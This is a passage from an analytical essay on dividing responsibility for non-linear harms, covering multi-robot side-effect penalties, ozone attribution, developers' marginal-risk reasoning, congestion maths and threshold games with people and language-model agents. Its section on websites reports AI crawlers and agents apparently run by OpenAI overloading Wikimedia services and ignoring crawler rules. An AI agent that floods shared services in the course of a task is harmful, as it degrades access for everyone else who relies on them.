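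Rustagi and Saisubramanian add R* to keep blame from becoming negative, but adding it also pushes the shares towards equality. Suppose two robots are in the worst possible state, where one could remove the whole penalty and the other could not change it. The first gets two thirds of the blame and the second gets one third. If there are 25 robots and only one can lower the penalty, by a tenth of R*, that robot gets 4.4 per cent of the blame and each of the others gets 4.0 per cent. Where damage has levelled off, no single robot can change much, so RECON splits the penalty almost equally.

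### What the robot experiments show

Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran simulations in three settings, with five layouts of each:

- Underwater robots collected chemical samples and could damage coral if several of them carried samples near it.
- Kitchen robots made soup and cleaned up, and caused a side effect when they brought food too close to the rubbish bins.
- Warehouse robots moved shelves and got in the way of human workers when several carried large shelves through the same corridor.

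When half the robots replanned, RECON produced lower side-effect penalties than two other methods in all three settings. One was the difference reward, an established technique that compares the team's result with and without one agent. The other was the considerate reward, which has each robot weigh its own task against an allowance for the others.

They also ran the underwater task with two real wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The table gives the average percentage of side-effect states the robots encountered, with standard deviations.

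| Method | Side-effect encounters |
|---|---|
| Naive (ignores side effects) | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
| RECON, extended version | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

In this table, the difference reward did barely better than ignoring side effects, and RECON did far better. The leveling off of damage is unlikely to explain such a large gap alone, because with only two robots and α = 1, removal charges would still cover about three quarters of the joint penalty. The results therefore don't prove that marginal charges fail when damage levels off.

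The way the robots plan further weakens that explanation. They put their tasks strictly first and use the penalty only to choose among plans that are equally good for the task, so halving every penalty would not change their choice. It could change what an agent does under an objective like u − μR, which trades task reward against the penalty. The experiment therefore tests whether each method marks the right states as harmful, but gives little evidence about whether the penalties are large enough.

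The comparison also has problems. The printed formula for the difference reward compares the current penalty with the highest penalty among the robot's alternatives. For a robot with a large shelf, the alternative might be a small shelf instead of no shelf, so the charge could be smaller than the robot's marginal harm. And the 10.33 per cent comes from a version of RECON that also learned to predict penalties in states outside the original plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say side effects may persist without this step, because the original blame values cover only the first set of plans. They describe no such extension for the difference reward.

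The considerate reward may be better evidence of an undercount. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think it did worse than the naive policy because the reduced joint penalties made each robot less cautious when there were few agents.

Engineers still use removal-style formulas to identify which agent caused a result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing a system's performance with how it performs when one agent follows a default policy, and lists debugging among the uses. If two agents independently make the same fatal mistake, this method gives each a score of zero, so an engineer debugging the failure would clear both. The guide also warns that agents often duplicate each other's work, and duplicated successes get no credit for the same reason. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead bases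 responsibility on Shapley shares, which would charge each of the hundred agents in the leak example £9,941.

### Ozone from ships

Atmospheric chemists face the same problem when they ask where ozone comes from. Ground-level ozone, which harms lungs and crops, forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight with methane and other carbon compounds. Ships, cars, soils and lightning all supply nitrogen oxides. As their concentration rises, each extra tonne tends to produce less ozone.

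Chemists use two main methods to attribute ozone to a source. The perturbation method runs a computer model twice, once with normal emissions and once with one source reduced, and compares the results. Tagging labels the nitrogen oxides from each source and follows the labels through the chemical reactions, so the labelled amounts of ozone always sum to the total.

Grewe, Tsati and Hoor (2010), in *On the attribution of contributions of atmospheric trace gases to emissions*, explain the difference between perturbation and tagging with a graph of ozone against emissions. Perturbation uses the slope of the curve at the current level of emissions, which corresponds to marginal damage. Tagging uses the slope of a straight line from the origin to the same point, which corresponds to average damage. In a simplified, strongly non-linear chemical system, 35.6 per cent of the perturbation estimates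 differed from the tagged contributions by more than half, compared with 0.4 per cent in a more linear system. Grewe, Tsati and Hoor estimate that perturbation in global models understates the contributions of emissions by roughly 5 to 25 per cent.

The gap can be much wider for a single source. *Understanding the effect of international ship NOx emissions on surface O3 concentration* (Nalam, Mertens and colleagues, August 2026) reports simulations of ozone over ten regions of North America, Europe and East Asia. Two tagging methods attributed about 10 per cent and 7.7 per cent of surface ozone to ships. The perturbation method, which cut ship emissions by 15 per cent and scaled up the effect, attributed about 2.3 per cent to them.

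Those percentages come from three different models, but Nalam and colleagues also ran both kinds of test within two of them. In the first, tagging attributed an average of 3.49 parts per billion of ozone to ships, and the scaled-up effect of the cut was 1.13, about a third as much. In the second, the figures were 3.10 and 0.70, so the perturbation method found less than a quarter of the tagged contribution.

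When ships emit more nitrogen oxides, these compete with nitrogen oxides from other sources, so each tonne from those sources produces less ozone. In the first model, extra ship emissions raised ship-labelled ozone in the lower atmosphere by about 3.0 million tonnes, but ozone from other sources fell by about 1.4 million tonnes, even though those sources' emissions stayed the same.

Part of the gap comes from scaling up the effect of a small cut. On a curve that levels off, the first 15 per cent cut lowers ozone less than later cuts of the same size, so removing ships entirely would lower it by more than the scaled-up figure. The simulations cover only one year, 2010, and the models overestimated summer ozone in most of the regions.

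Grewe and colleagues describe a check that can give false reassurance. An earlier modelling project cut road, ship and aircraft emissions by 5 per cent each, first separately and then together. The separate effects summed to the joint effect, with errors of 0 per cent near the ground and 0.6 per cent higher up. But cuts this small show only how ozone responds near current emission levels, so their effects can add up correctly and still miss most of the ozone that the sources produce together.

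Marginal harm can be negative. In winter, extra nitrogen oxides from ships in the Baltic and North Seas slightly lower ozone over north-western Europe, because there is too little sunlight to rebuild the ozone they destroy. A marginal penalty based only on ozone would reward those ships for emitting more.

Nalam and colleagues see perturbation and tagging as suited to different purposes. Perturbation is for a regulator estimating what a cut in ship emissions would achieve, and tagging is for dividing existing ozone among its sources. The two tagging methods disagree about the ships' share, though, because they treat the carbon compounds differently.

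### AI developers and marginal risk

AI companies use similar reasoning about their own models. Marginal risk here is the risk a new model adds relative to some baseline, and absolute risk is the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers increasingly rely on marginal risk but choose different baselines.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose three companies offer models that are equally useful to someone making a weapon. Against a pre-AI baseline, each model adds the full risk, which is its isolated harm, but against a post-AI baseline it adds nothing because the other two are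 already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

If the companies had released their models one after another and each had counted the risk it added at the time, the first would have accepted responsibility for the whole risk. The companies' counts would no longer add up to the whole risk once the first company updated its model and used the other two companies' models as its baseline.

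Under its policy, for instance, Microsoft considers how much capability a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

There is a reasonable case for judging models this way. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model deprives ordinary users of it and does little to stop the attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but adds that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm the model may cause later. European transport regulators apply a related rule that a new system must bring no more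 risk than the best existing one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than absolute risk.

But the defence works only for harms that have levelled off. GovAI says that accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, probably increase with the number of users. If a company weakens its safeguards because its rivals have done so, its own users face more accidents. GovAI also warns that one company's defection could lead many others to lower their standards at once, or that standards could slip gradually. If each new model may be 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest available, 15 releases are enough to double the risk, though no single release looks alarming.

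People can easily misjudge how much smaller marginal risk is than total risk. The post *marginal risk is bs* argues that because there are three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. That would be right if each developer added the same amount of risk. A commenter replied with an example of a catastrophe that can happen only once. In the example, three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The total risk is then 89.3 per cent. Without one of the developers it is 86.4 per cent, so each developer's marginal risk is 2.9 percentage points, about 31 times smaller than the total. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example strengthens the post's main complaint that marginal risk can make an unacceptable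 danger look small.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from judging itself on absolute risk alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

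Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This differs from the claim that one more model makes little difference, because it implies that the marginal harm of Anthropic's continued work could be negative. The argument depends on a prediction about how rivals would behave, and Anthropic says that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, adds that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise.

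Critics reply that this kind of reasoning discourages cooperation. *marginal risk is bs* argues that developers should coordinate to avoid building any AI that poses an unacceptable risk. Anthropic accepts part of this, since it favours having outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. It has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. Assessing an agreement to coordinate requires comparing a world where all developers hold back with one where none does, and no single company's marginal risk measures that difference.

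## Congestion, where marginal penalties add up to more than the harm

Each extra user of a shared resource that is nearly full but still working slows it down more than the last one did, whereas one more contributor to a harm that has levelled off changes little. Someone who joins a queue waits and also makes other people wait longer. If all the users are alike, each one's average share of the waiting is their own wait. Their marginal harm is larger because it also includes the delay they cause everyone else.

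*Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints* (Jacobovic and Levering, 2023) defines the delay a customer causes others as the waiting time everyone else would save if that customer dropped their request and left. This is the removal test, except that it leaves out the customer's own wait. The paper points out that customers ignore this delay when they decide whether to join the queue.

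### A queue with one server

Suppose a database answers one query at a time, in order of arrival, and queries come in at random. If X queries arrive each second and each takes s seconds to answer on average, the database is busy for a fraction ρ = X·s of the time. Engineers call ρ the utilisation. We can take the harm to be the time queries spend waiting before the database starts on them. The total waiting per second is then the average number of queries in the queue, which a standard result in queueing theory gives as

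D = K · ρ² / (1 − ρ)

K depends only on how much the queries vary in length. The damage elasticity has two parts: ρ² contributes 2, and 1/(1 − ρ) contributes ρ/(1 − ρ). For small agents, this gives

marginal harm / average harm = 2 + ρ/(1 − ρ) = (2 − ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The table uses an average query length of one second and K = 1, a common assumption about how much queries vary.

| Utilisation | Average wait | Total waiting added by one more query | Ratio |
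|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 second | 3 seconds | 3 |
| 90% | 9 seconds | 99 seconds | 11 |
| 99% | 99 seconds | 9,999 seconds | 101 |

At 90 per cent utilisation, the database has only a tenth of its time free to clear a backlog. Other queries keep arriving while it catches up, so an extra one-second query keeps it busy for ten more seconds on average. Many queries that arrive before it is next idle wait longer as a result.

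Long queries cause disproportionate delay. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) notes that the expected delay to others is a convex function of the extra job's length. In the example at 90 per cent utilisation, a ten-second query delays others about 15 times as much as a one-second query.

The ratio assumes that queries arrive independently and at the same average rate however long the queue gets, so agents never give up or retry. If queries were all the same length and arrived at perfectly even intervals, none would wait until utilisation passed 100 per cent. The ratio also assumes that the database never sits idle while a query is waiting, that it doesn't favour short queries, and that the load stays steady for long enough that the queue settles to its average length. With several servers the formula changes, but the ratio still rises steeply near full use.

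Each agent must also account for only a small part of the traffic. If ten equal agents produce all the load at 90 per cent utilisation, removing one lowers utilisation to 81 per cent, where the curve is much flatter. The ten marginal harms then sum to 5.7 times the total waiting instead of 11 times. With a hundred equal agents, the marginal harms sum to 10.1 times the total. Testing the ten agents one at a time on an empty database would reveal, in total, only about 1 per cent of the waiting they cause together.

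### Traffic on a road

Roads have a gentler curve. Transport researchers often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which *Selfishness need not be bad* (2017) traces to 1964. In the version with a fourth power, which *Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) uses to simulate the effects of road charges, the journey time is

t = t₀ · [1 + b · (X/C)⁴]

Here t₀ is the journey time on an empty road, X is the traffic and C is the road's capacity. The constant b is often 0.15, as in *A Hybrid Inverse Optimization-Stochastic Programming Framework for Network Protection* (2021).

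Each driver's delay is the part of the journey time above t₀, which rises with the fourth power of traffic. To get the total delay, we multiply by the number of drivers, so the total rises with the fifth power:

D(X) = b · t₀ · X⁵ / C⁴

Total delay follows a power curve with k = 5, so marginal delay is five times average delay at every level of traffic. *Congestion costs incurred on Indian Roads* (2017) describes an early method that multiplies the cost per vehicle by one plus the elasticity of that cost. Delay per driver has an elasticity of four, so this method also gives a multiplier of five.

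Suppose a road takes 20 minutes to drive when empty and carries 2,000 cars an hour, its full capacity, at which each driver loses 3 minutes. One more car an hour adds 15 minutes of total delay, 3 for its own driver and 12 spread across the other drivers. Each of the others loses only about a third of a second, too little to notice. But if every driver were charged for the full 15 minutes, the charges would add up to 500 hours for every 100 hours of actual delay.

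The multiplier of five applies only to delay. If a designer counted all driving time as harm, the average would be 23 minutes and the marginal figure 35, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio is lower because both figures include the 20 minutes each driver would need on an empty road, which marginal penalties count correctly.

### Harm to others and harm to the agent itself

Drivers already have a reason to avoid their own 3 minutes of delay. Similarly, if an AI agent's task score falls when it has to wait, a penalty for its full marginal harm would count its own delay twice. The designer can avoid this by penalizing only the delay to others, which is four fifths of the marginal harm on the road. Tolls of this kind lead drivers to the best overall flow of traffic, according to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), but they can make traffic worse if the planner misjudges demand.

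Other agents have task scores that ignore time. Suppose a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, collects pages overnight that nobody needs before morning. Its own waiting harms no one, so the designer can leave it out of D. But when a person sits at a screen until the agent finishes, the wait harms that person, and the penalty should include it unless the task score already does.

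Charging each agent only for the delay it causes others doesn't always remove the overcount. For small, identical agents, these charges sum to the total delay multiplied by one less than the elasticity. That is four times the total on the road, and 1/(1 − ρ) times the total in the queue, or ten times at 90 per cent utilisation. The charges equal the total only when the elasticity is two, as it is when each user's delay is proportional to traffic.

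The overcount can persist even when the designer counts only harm to people. Suppose people's queries keep the database busy half the time, and many small agents raise its utilisation to 90 per cent. The average number of people's queries waiting rises from 0.5 to 4.5, an increase of 4. The agents' marginal harms, counting only people's waiting, sum to 20, which is five times the actual increase. A large amount of human activity almost removed the overcount on the firm lawn, but it remains large here because the agents push the database onto a much steeper part of its curve.

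### What websites and maintainers have reported

To show that damage from AI traffic is convex, a service would need to publish its delays or failures at several levels of traffic. Most organisations that have complained about AI traffic have published only traffic figures.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has released some of the most detailed figures. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. This is because Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages close to its readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come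 from a central data centre. The figures show a heavy load and a higher cost per request, but neither makes the curve convex. When the same page is requested repeatedly, the copies make the curve concave, because the first request costs more to serve than later ones.

One incident does suggest convex damage. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of one of his debates, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. A few of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say the network should have coped, but growth in bot traffic had left less spare capacity for surges. If they are right, the same bot traffic did more damage on top of a surge than it would have on a quiet day. But this was a single event, and they give no estimate of the delay without the bots.

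Crawlers that slow down when a server struggles can keep it from reaching the point where each extra request does the most harm. Search-engine crawlers traditionally did this, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026), but many newer bots send requests as fast as they can. By March 2026 the foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of automated requests from crawlers that broke its rules.

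A more serious failure began on 7 May 2026 at the Wikidata Query Service, which people and programs use to search Wikimedia's database of facts. According to the engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), scrapers overloaded the service until queries timed out for many users. The overload also delayed the service's updates, which triggered a safeguard that limited requests to the main Wikidata site. Engineers restricted the most aggressive scrapers on 8 May, but the outage continued through the weekend. On 11 May they found and blocked another scraper, and timeouts returned to their usual rate.

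Blocking that scraper was a removal test. It stopped nearly all of the remaining excess timeouts, so those timeouts were the scraper's marginal harm. We would expect this result on the steep part of a convex curve, but it could also happen if the scraper sent most of the traffic. The engineers didn't report its share of the traffic, so the case is strong evidence of serious harm but weaker evidence of convexity.

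In October, the Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reported that AI agents the foundation believes OpenAI operated had made hundreds of thousands of queries to the same service, and that their traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. The engineers named no company in their log. OpenAI said it was examining the activity with the foundation, according to Entrevue's *Des agents IA d’OpenAI ont submergé Wikipedia de millions de requêtes* (2026).

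An outage at GitHub, which stores and manages software code, came closer to showing how sharply damage can rise. It lasted seven hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026. The Indian Express' *GitHub traces 7-hour outage to critical infrastructure failure* quotes the company's explanation that it had failed to expand critical components before demand exceeded their capacity. Diario TI's *Caída de GitHub* (2026) reports that about 20 per cent of web and API requests (requests from other programs) failed at the worst point. Slow replies also triggered a fault that made a code editor repeat its requests, raising traffic to one service from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Damage is very convex around a service's limit when crossing that limit makes the service generate more of its own traffic. GitHub has not said how much of the August load came from agents.

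GitHub's traffic figures alone would not show this, because more commits, or saved code changes, do not necessarily mean more delay. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that developers and their agents made 2.9 billion commits in August and 7.4 billion in September. Agents started over 40 per cent of September's pull requests, which are proposals to merge code. But GitHub also added a great deal of computing capacity during the year, and new capacity moves the steep part of the delay curve to higher traffic levels.

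Smaller hosts of open-source code have also reported outages, but in less detail. An article in the AI Incident Database describes how the GNOME software project began making visitors' computers solve a small puzzle to keep out scrapers that were causing outages. It also cites a complaint by Drew DeVault, founder of the code host SourceHut, that AI crawlers request pages that take a lot of computing to produce. We can infer from such outages that traffic passed some limit, but not how delays grew beforehand.

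For software maintainers, the scarce resource is human attention. The data-transfer tool curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. According to the Linux news site LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed the volume of poor AI-generated reports. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* says he counted seven submissions in one sixteen-hour period. That is a heavy load for a small team, but it doesn't show that the damage is convex. If every false report takes an hour to dismiss, the tenth does as much harm as the first. The curve would be convex if each additional false report delayed genuine ones by more than the last, but his figures don't measure delays. A charge on every AI-assisted report would also fall on useful ones. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred that led to corrections.

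### When the service has already failed

In the queue formula, waiting time grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100 per cent. Real services reject requests or let them time out, so the harm stops growing once everyone's requests are failing.

Suppose a website can answer 100 requests a second and rejects any excess at random. People send 20 requests a second, and the harm is the number of these that fail. If agents send A requests a second, there is no harm until A passes 80. Above that, the harm per second is

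D(A) = 20 · [1 − 100/(20 + A)]

| Agents' requests per second | People's failed requests per second | Sum of marginal harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| 180 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 480 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 0.24 |
| 980 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.11 |

The site starts rejecting requests when the agents send more than 80 a second, but marginal charges keep overcounting the harm until the agents send about 169 a second. By then, more than 45 per cent of people's requests are failing. At 980 requests a second, nine in ten of their requests fail, and the charges cover only about a ninth of the harm.

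Something similar may have happened at Wikidata. If the scraper that engineers found on 11 May could overload the service by itself, the scrapers they had restricted three days earlier caused little marginal harm while that one was running.

Requests to a failed service can still do damage if they prolong the failure. Diario TI reports that scrapers complicated GitHub's recovery from an outage in August, although they had not caused it. A count of failed requests at one moment leaves this damage out, so a designer would need to measure harm over the whole outage, including the extra recovery time.

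## Thresholds and tipping points, where the error changes direction

Traffic to the website that rejected excess requests did no harm until it passed the limit, and then the harm grew gradually. Other harms occur all at once when activity reaches a threshold. If just enough agents act to reach it, removing any one of them would prevent the harm, so each is penalized for all of it and the penalties total many times the harm. If one more agent acts, removing any single agent no longer prevents the harm, so the penalties total zero.

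### A threshold at a known level

Suppose a footbridge collapses as soon as 100 delivery robots stand on it together, and a new bridge costs £1 million. The threshold T is 100 robots, and the harm H is £1 million.

| Robots on the bridge | Damage | Marginal harm of each robot | Sum of marginal harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 100 | £1 million | £1 million | £100 million |
| 101 | £1 million | £0 | £0 |

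With 99 robots, the bridge stands, and removing one changes nothing. With 100, it collapses, but removing any one robot would have saved it, so each pays the full £1 million. With 101, the bridge would still have collapsed with one fewer robot, so nobody pays.

If the robots differ in weight, robot i pays the whole of H when the load reaches the threshold with it and falls short without it:

X − xᵢ < T ≤ X

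Suppose 99 robots weigh one unit each and another weighs three, for a total load of 102. Without the heavy robot the load would be 99, below the threshold, so it pays £1 million. Removing one light robot would leave 101, still above the threshold, so the light robots pay nothing. The penalties happen to add up to the correct total because exactly one robot was heavy enough to make the difference.

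### A threshold nobody knows exactly

Engineers can usually give only a range for the load that would bring a bridge down. Suppose their estimate follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 robots and a standard deviation of 10, so there are about two chances in three that the threshold lies between 90 and 110. F(X) is the probability that X robots are enough to cause a collapse, and the expected damage is H · F(X), an S-shaped curve. Its slope is H · f(X), where f is the probability density of the threshold. For small agents, f(X) is roughly the chance that the bridge falls with X robots but would have stood with one fewer. The ratio of marginal to average harm is therefore

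X · f(X) / F(X)

The cost of the bridge cancels out.

| Robots | Chance of collapse | Expected damage | Marginal harm of each | Sum of marginal harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.3% | £22,800 | £5,400 | £432,000 | 19.0 |
| 90 | 15.9% | £159,000 | £24,200 | £2.18 million | 13.7 |
| 100 | 50.0% | £500,000 | £39,900 | £3.99 million | 8.0 |
| 110 | 84.1% | £841,000 | £24,200 | £2.66 million | 3.2 |
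| 120 | 97.7% | £977,000 | £5,400 | £648,000 | 0.66 |

These totals average over the three cases in the first table. If the threshold is exactly X, each of the X robots pays for the whole bridge. Otherwise, none of them pays. With 90 robots, an exact match is unlikely, but it brings in £90 million, which pushes the average far above the expected damage.

The charges overcount the harm until there are about 118 robots, when average expected harm per robot peaks, and undercount it after that. By then the chance of collapse is already 96 per cent. The penalty also doesn't show which side of the threshold the robots are on, because each robot pays £5,400 both when there are 80 robots and the bridge will almost certainly stand, and when there are 120 and it will almost certainly fall.

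Knowing the threshold more precisely makes the overcount larger but limits it to a narrower range of robot numbers. If the engineers halve the standard deviation to 5, the ratio at 100 robots doubles to 16, and the point where the overcount becomes an undercount moves down to about 110. The assumed distribution matters too. If the threshold is uniformly distributed between 90 and 110, the ratio is 10 at 100 robots and 5.5 at 110, then drops to zero above 110.

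### A penalty tuned for a smaller population

Suppose the penalties for 90 robots total 13.7 times the expected damage, so the operator divides each penalty by 13.7. The corrected penalties match the expected damage at 90 robots, but if the operator keeps the same correction as the fleet grows, they cover only 58 per cent of the expected damage at 100 robots, 23 per cent at 110 and 5 per cent at 120. They fall short as soon as the fleet grows, long before the uncorrected penalties would.

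An operator might instead measure the marginal harm once and charge it as a fixed fee. A fee of £5,400, measured with 80 robots, is less than a seventh of the marginal harm when there are 100. It becomes accurate again at 120 robots, but by then it is too late to be much use. To avoid both mistakes, the operator has to recalculate the penalty as the fleet grows, which requires good estimates of the threshold and the number of robots on the bridge.

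### Mistaken beliefs about the threshold or the other agents

An agent that calculates its own penalty has to rely on its beliefs. Suppose 100 robots are on the bridge, so the correct penalty is £39,900. A robot that thinks the most likely threshold is 120 will calculate £5,400, because it believes the bridge is fairly safe. A robot that thinks the most likely threshold is 80 will also calculate £5,400, because it believes the bridge will probably collapse with or without it. Miscounting the other robots has the same effect, because with this distribution the penalty depends only on the gap between the load and the most likely threshold. Underestimating the load by 20 robots is therefore equivalent to overestimating the threshold by 20.

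Overconfidence can do more damage. With 90 robots on the bridge, a robot that correctly puts the mean at 100 but thinks the standard deviation is 2 will calculate a penalty of 74p instead of £24,200.

Errors that average out to zero still distort the penalties. Suppose each robot's estimate of the load is right on average but has a standard deviation of 10. The average penalty at 100 robots falls from £39,900 to £28,200, because f peaks there, so guessing too high or too low lowers the penalty. At 120 robots, the same errors raise the average from £5,400 to £10,400.

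*On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports that in earlier experiments, the less certain people were about the size of a shared resource, the more likely they were to overestimate it and take too much. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, review these experiments and add that the effect was clear only when the uncertainty increased greatly. An agent with the same bias would set its penalty too low while activity was below the likely threshold, when holding back could still prevent the harm.

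### Experiments with people

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg also tested how people behave near a threshold. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for a joint project, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost a larger sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

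When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each, eight of ten groups succeeded. In each of the two failures, one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups bought so few that the loss was certain, and the tenth only cut its risk to 93 per cent.

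The 2014 study added three narrower ranges, bringing the total to 500 students. Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated in advance where cooperation should break down. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so it is worth buying only if €15/w is at least €0.95, which requires a range no wider than 15.8 chips.

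| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought by a group | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

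The six other groups in the 145–155 games still had some chance of escaping the loss, but no group in the 140–160 games did. Widening the range by ten chips changed the result, as the model predicted. The model was less accurate about how many chips students would buy. It predicted that they would buy none once the range was too wide, but many bought the ten cheap chips.

In a theoretical paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes nature as enforcing an agreement when countries know where the threshold is. A later experiment suggests that knowing the threshold is not always enough. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people recruited online into groups of five. Each person started with 40 tokens and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group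 fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had kept. All the groups succeeded with a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent did with a known threshold of 150, which required three quarters of the group's tokens.

Uncertainty also did less harm in the easier game. Groups facing a threshold between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100. In the harder game, where the threshold was between 100 and 200, only 28 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens.

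Hurlstone and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn halfway through that the threshold is harder to meet than they thought. Two sets of groups were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. After five rounds, one set learned that the range was now 135–165, and the other that it was 145–155. Both sets contributed much more in the second half, but only 28 per cent of groups in the first set and 36 per cent in the second reached 150 tokens. Groups could contribute at most 100 tokens in the remaining rounds, so those that had contributed fewer than 50 could no longer reach 150.

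### Experiments with language-model agents

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,950 similar games with five language models. Six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their total contributions were below 120, they all lost their savings with probability p. To maximize its average payoff, a group should contribute nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when p is above one half.

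Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share, 20 units per player, at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

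Some models also kept contributing when they could no longer affect the result. Playing with five scripted partners that always contributed 4, Grok 4.20 put in an average of 16.2 units after the group had reached its target, and Qwen3-235B put in 8.1. Huynh and colleagues did not show the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of this.

The games also show that one agent can decide whether a group at the threshold succeeds. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 units per round, so six copies reached 120 with nothing to spare and never failed. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round. When it replaced one of the Gemini copies, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up the shortfall because they tended to contribute slightly more than their share.

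Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested larger groups by having three models write strategies as computer code. In their threshold game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. The worst result for the group was falling one contributor short, because nearly half the players had then contributed without producing the benefit. The researchers simulated users who copied whichever model and instructions earned more, and scored the outcomes on a scale where 0 is the worst possible total payoff and 100 the best. Groups of four settled at 57 and groups of 64 at 23, by which point strategies written to be selfish made up 91 per cent of the population in the larger groups.

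In both studies, the models were given the threshold, so neither study tests whether uncertainty about it stops AI agents from cooperating, as it did with the students. Huynh and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the five models and the one game they tested.

### From preventing a loss to paying for harm

Contributing to prevention and refraining from harm can be mathematically the same choice. The ten Magdeburg students could buy 200 chips together and needed to buy 150 to avoid the loss. If we count each unbought chip as a unit of harmful activity, the loss occurs when activity exceeds 50.

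In *Public good provision and public bad prevention* (1998), groups played twenty rounds of a threshold game, presented either as providing something good or as preventing something bad. Groups behaved similarly in both versions at first, but differences appeared after about five rounds and then grew. Results from contribution games may therefore not carry over exactly to games about causing harm, even when the players are people.

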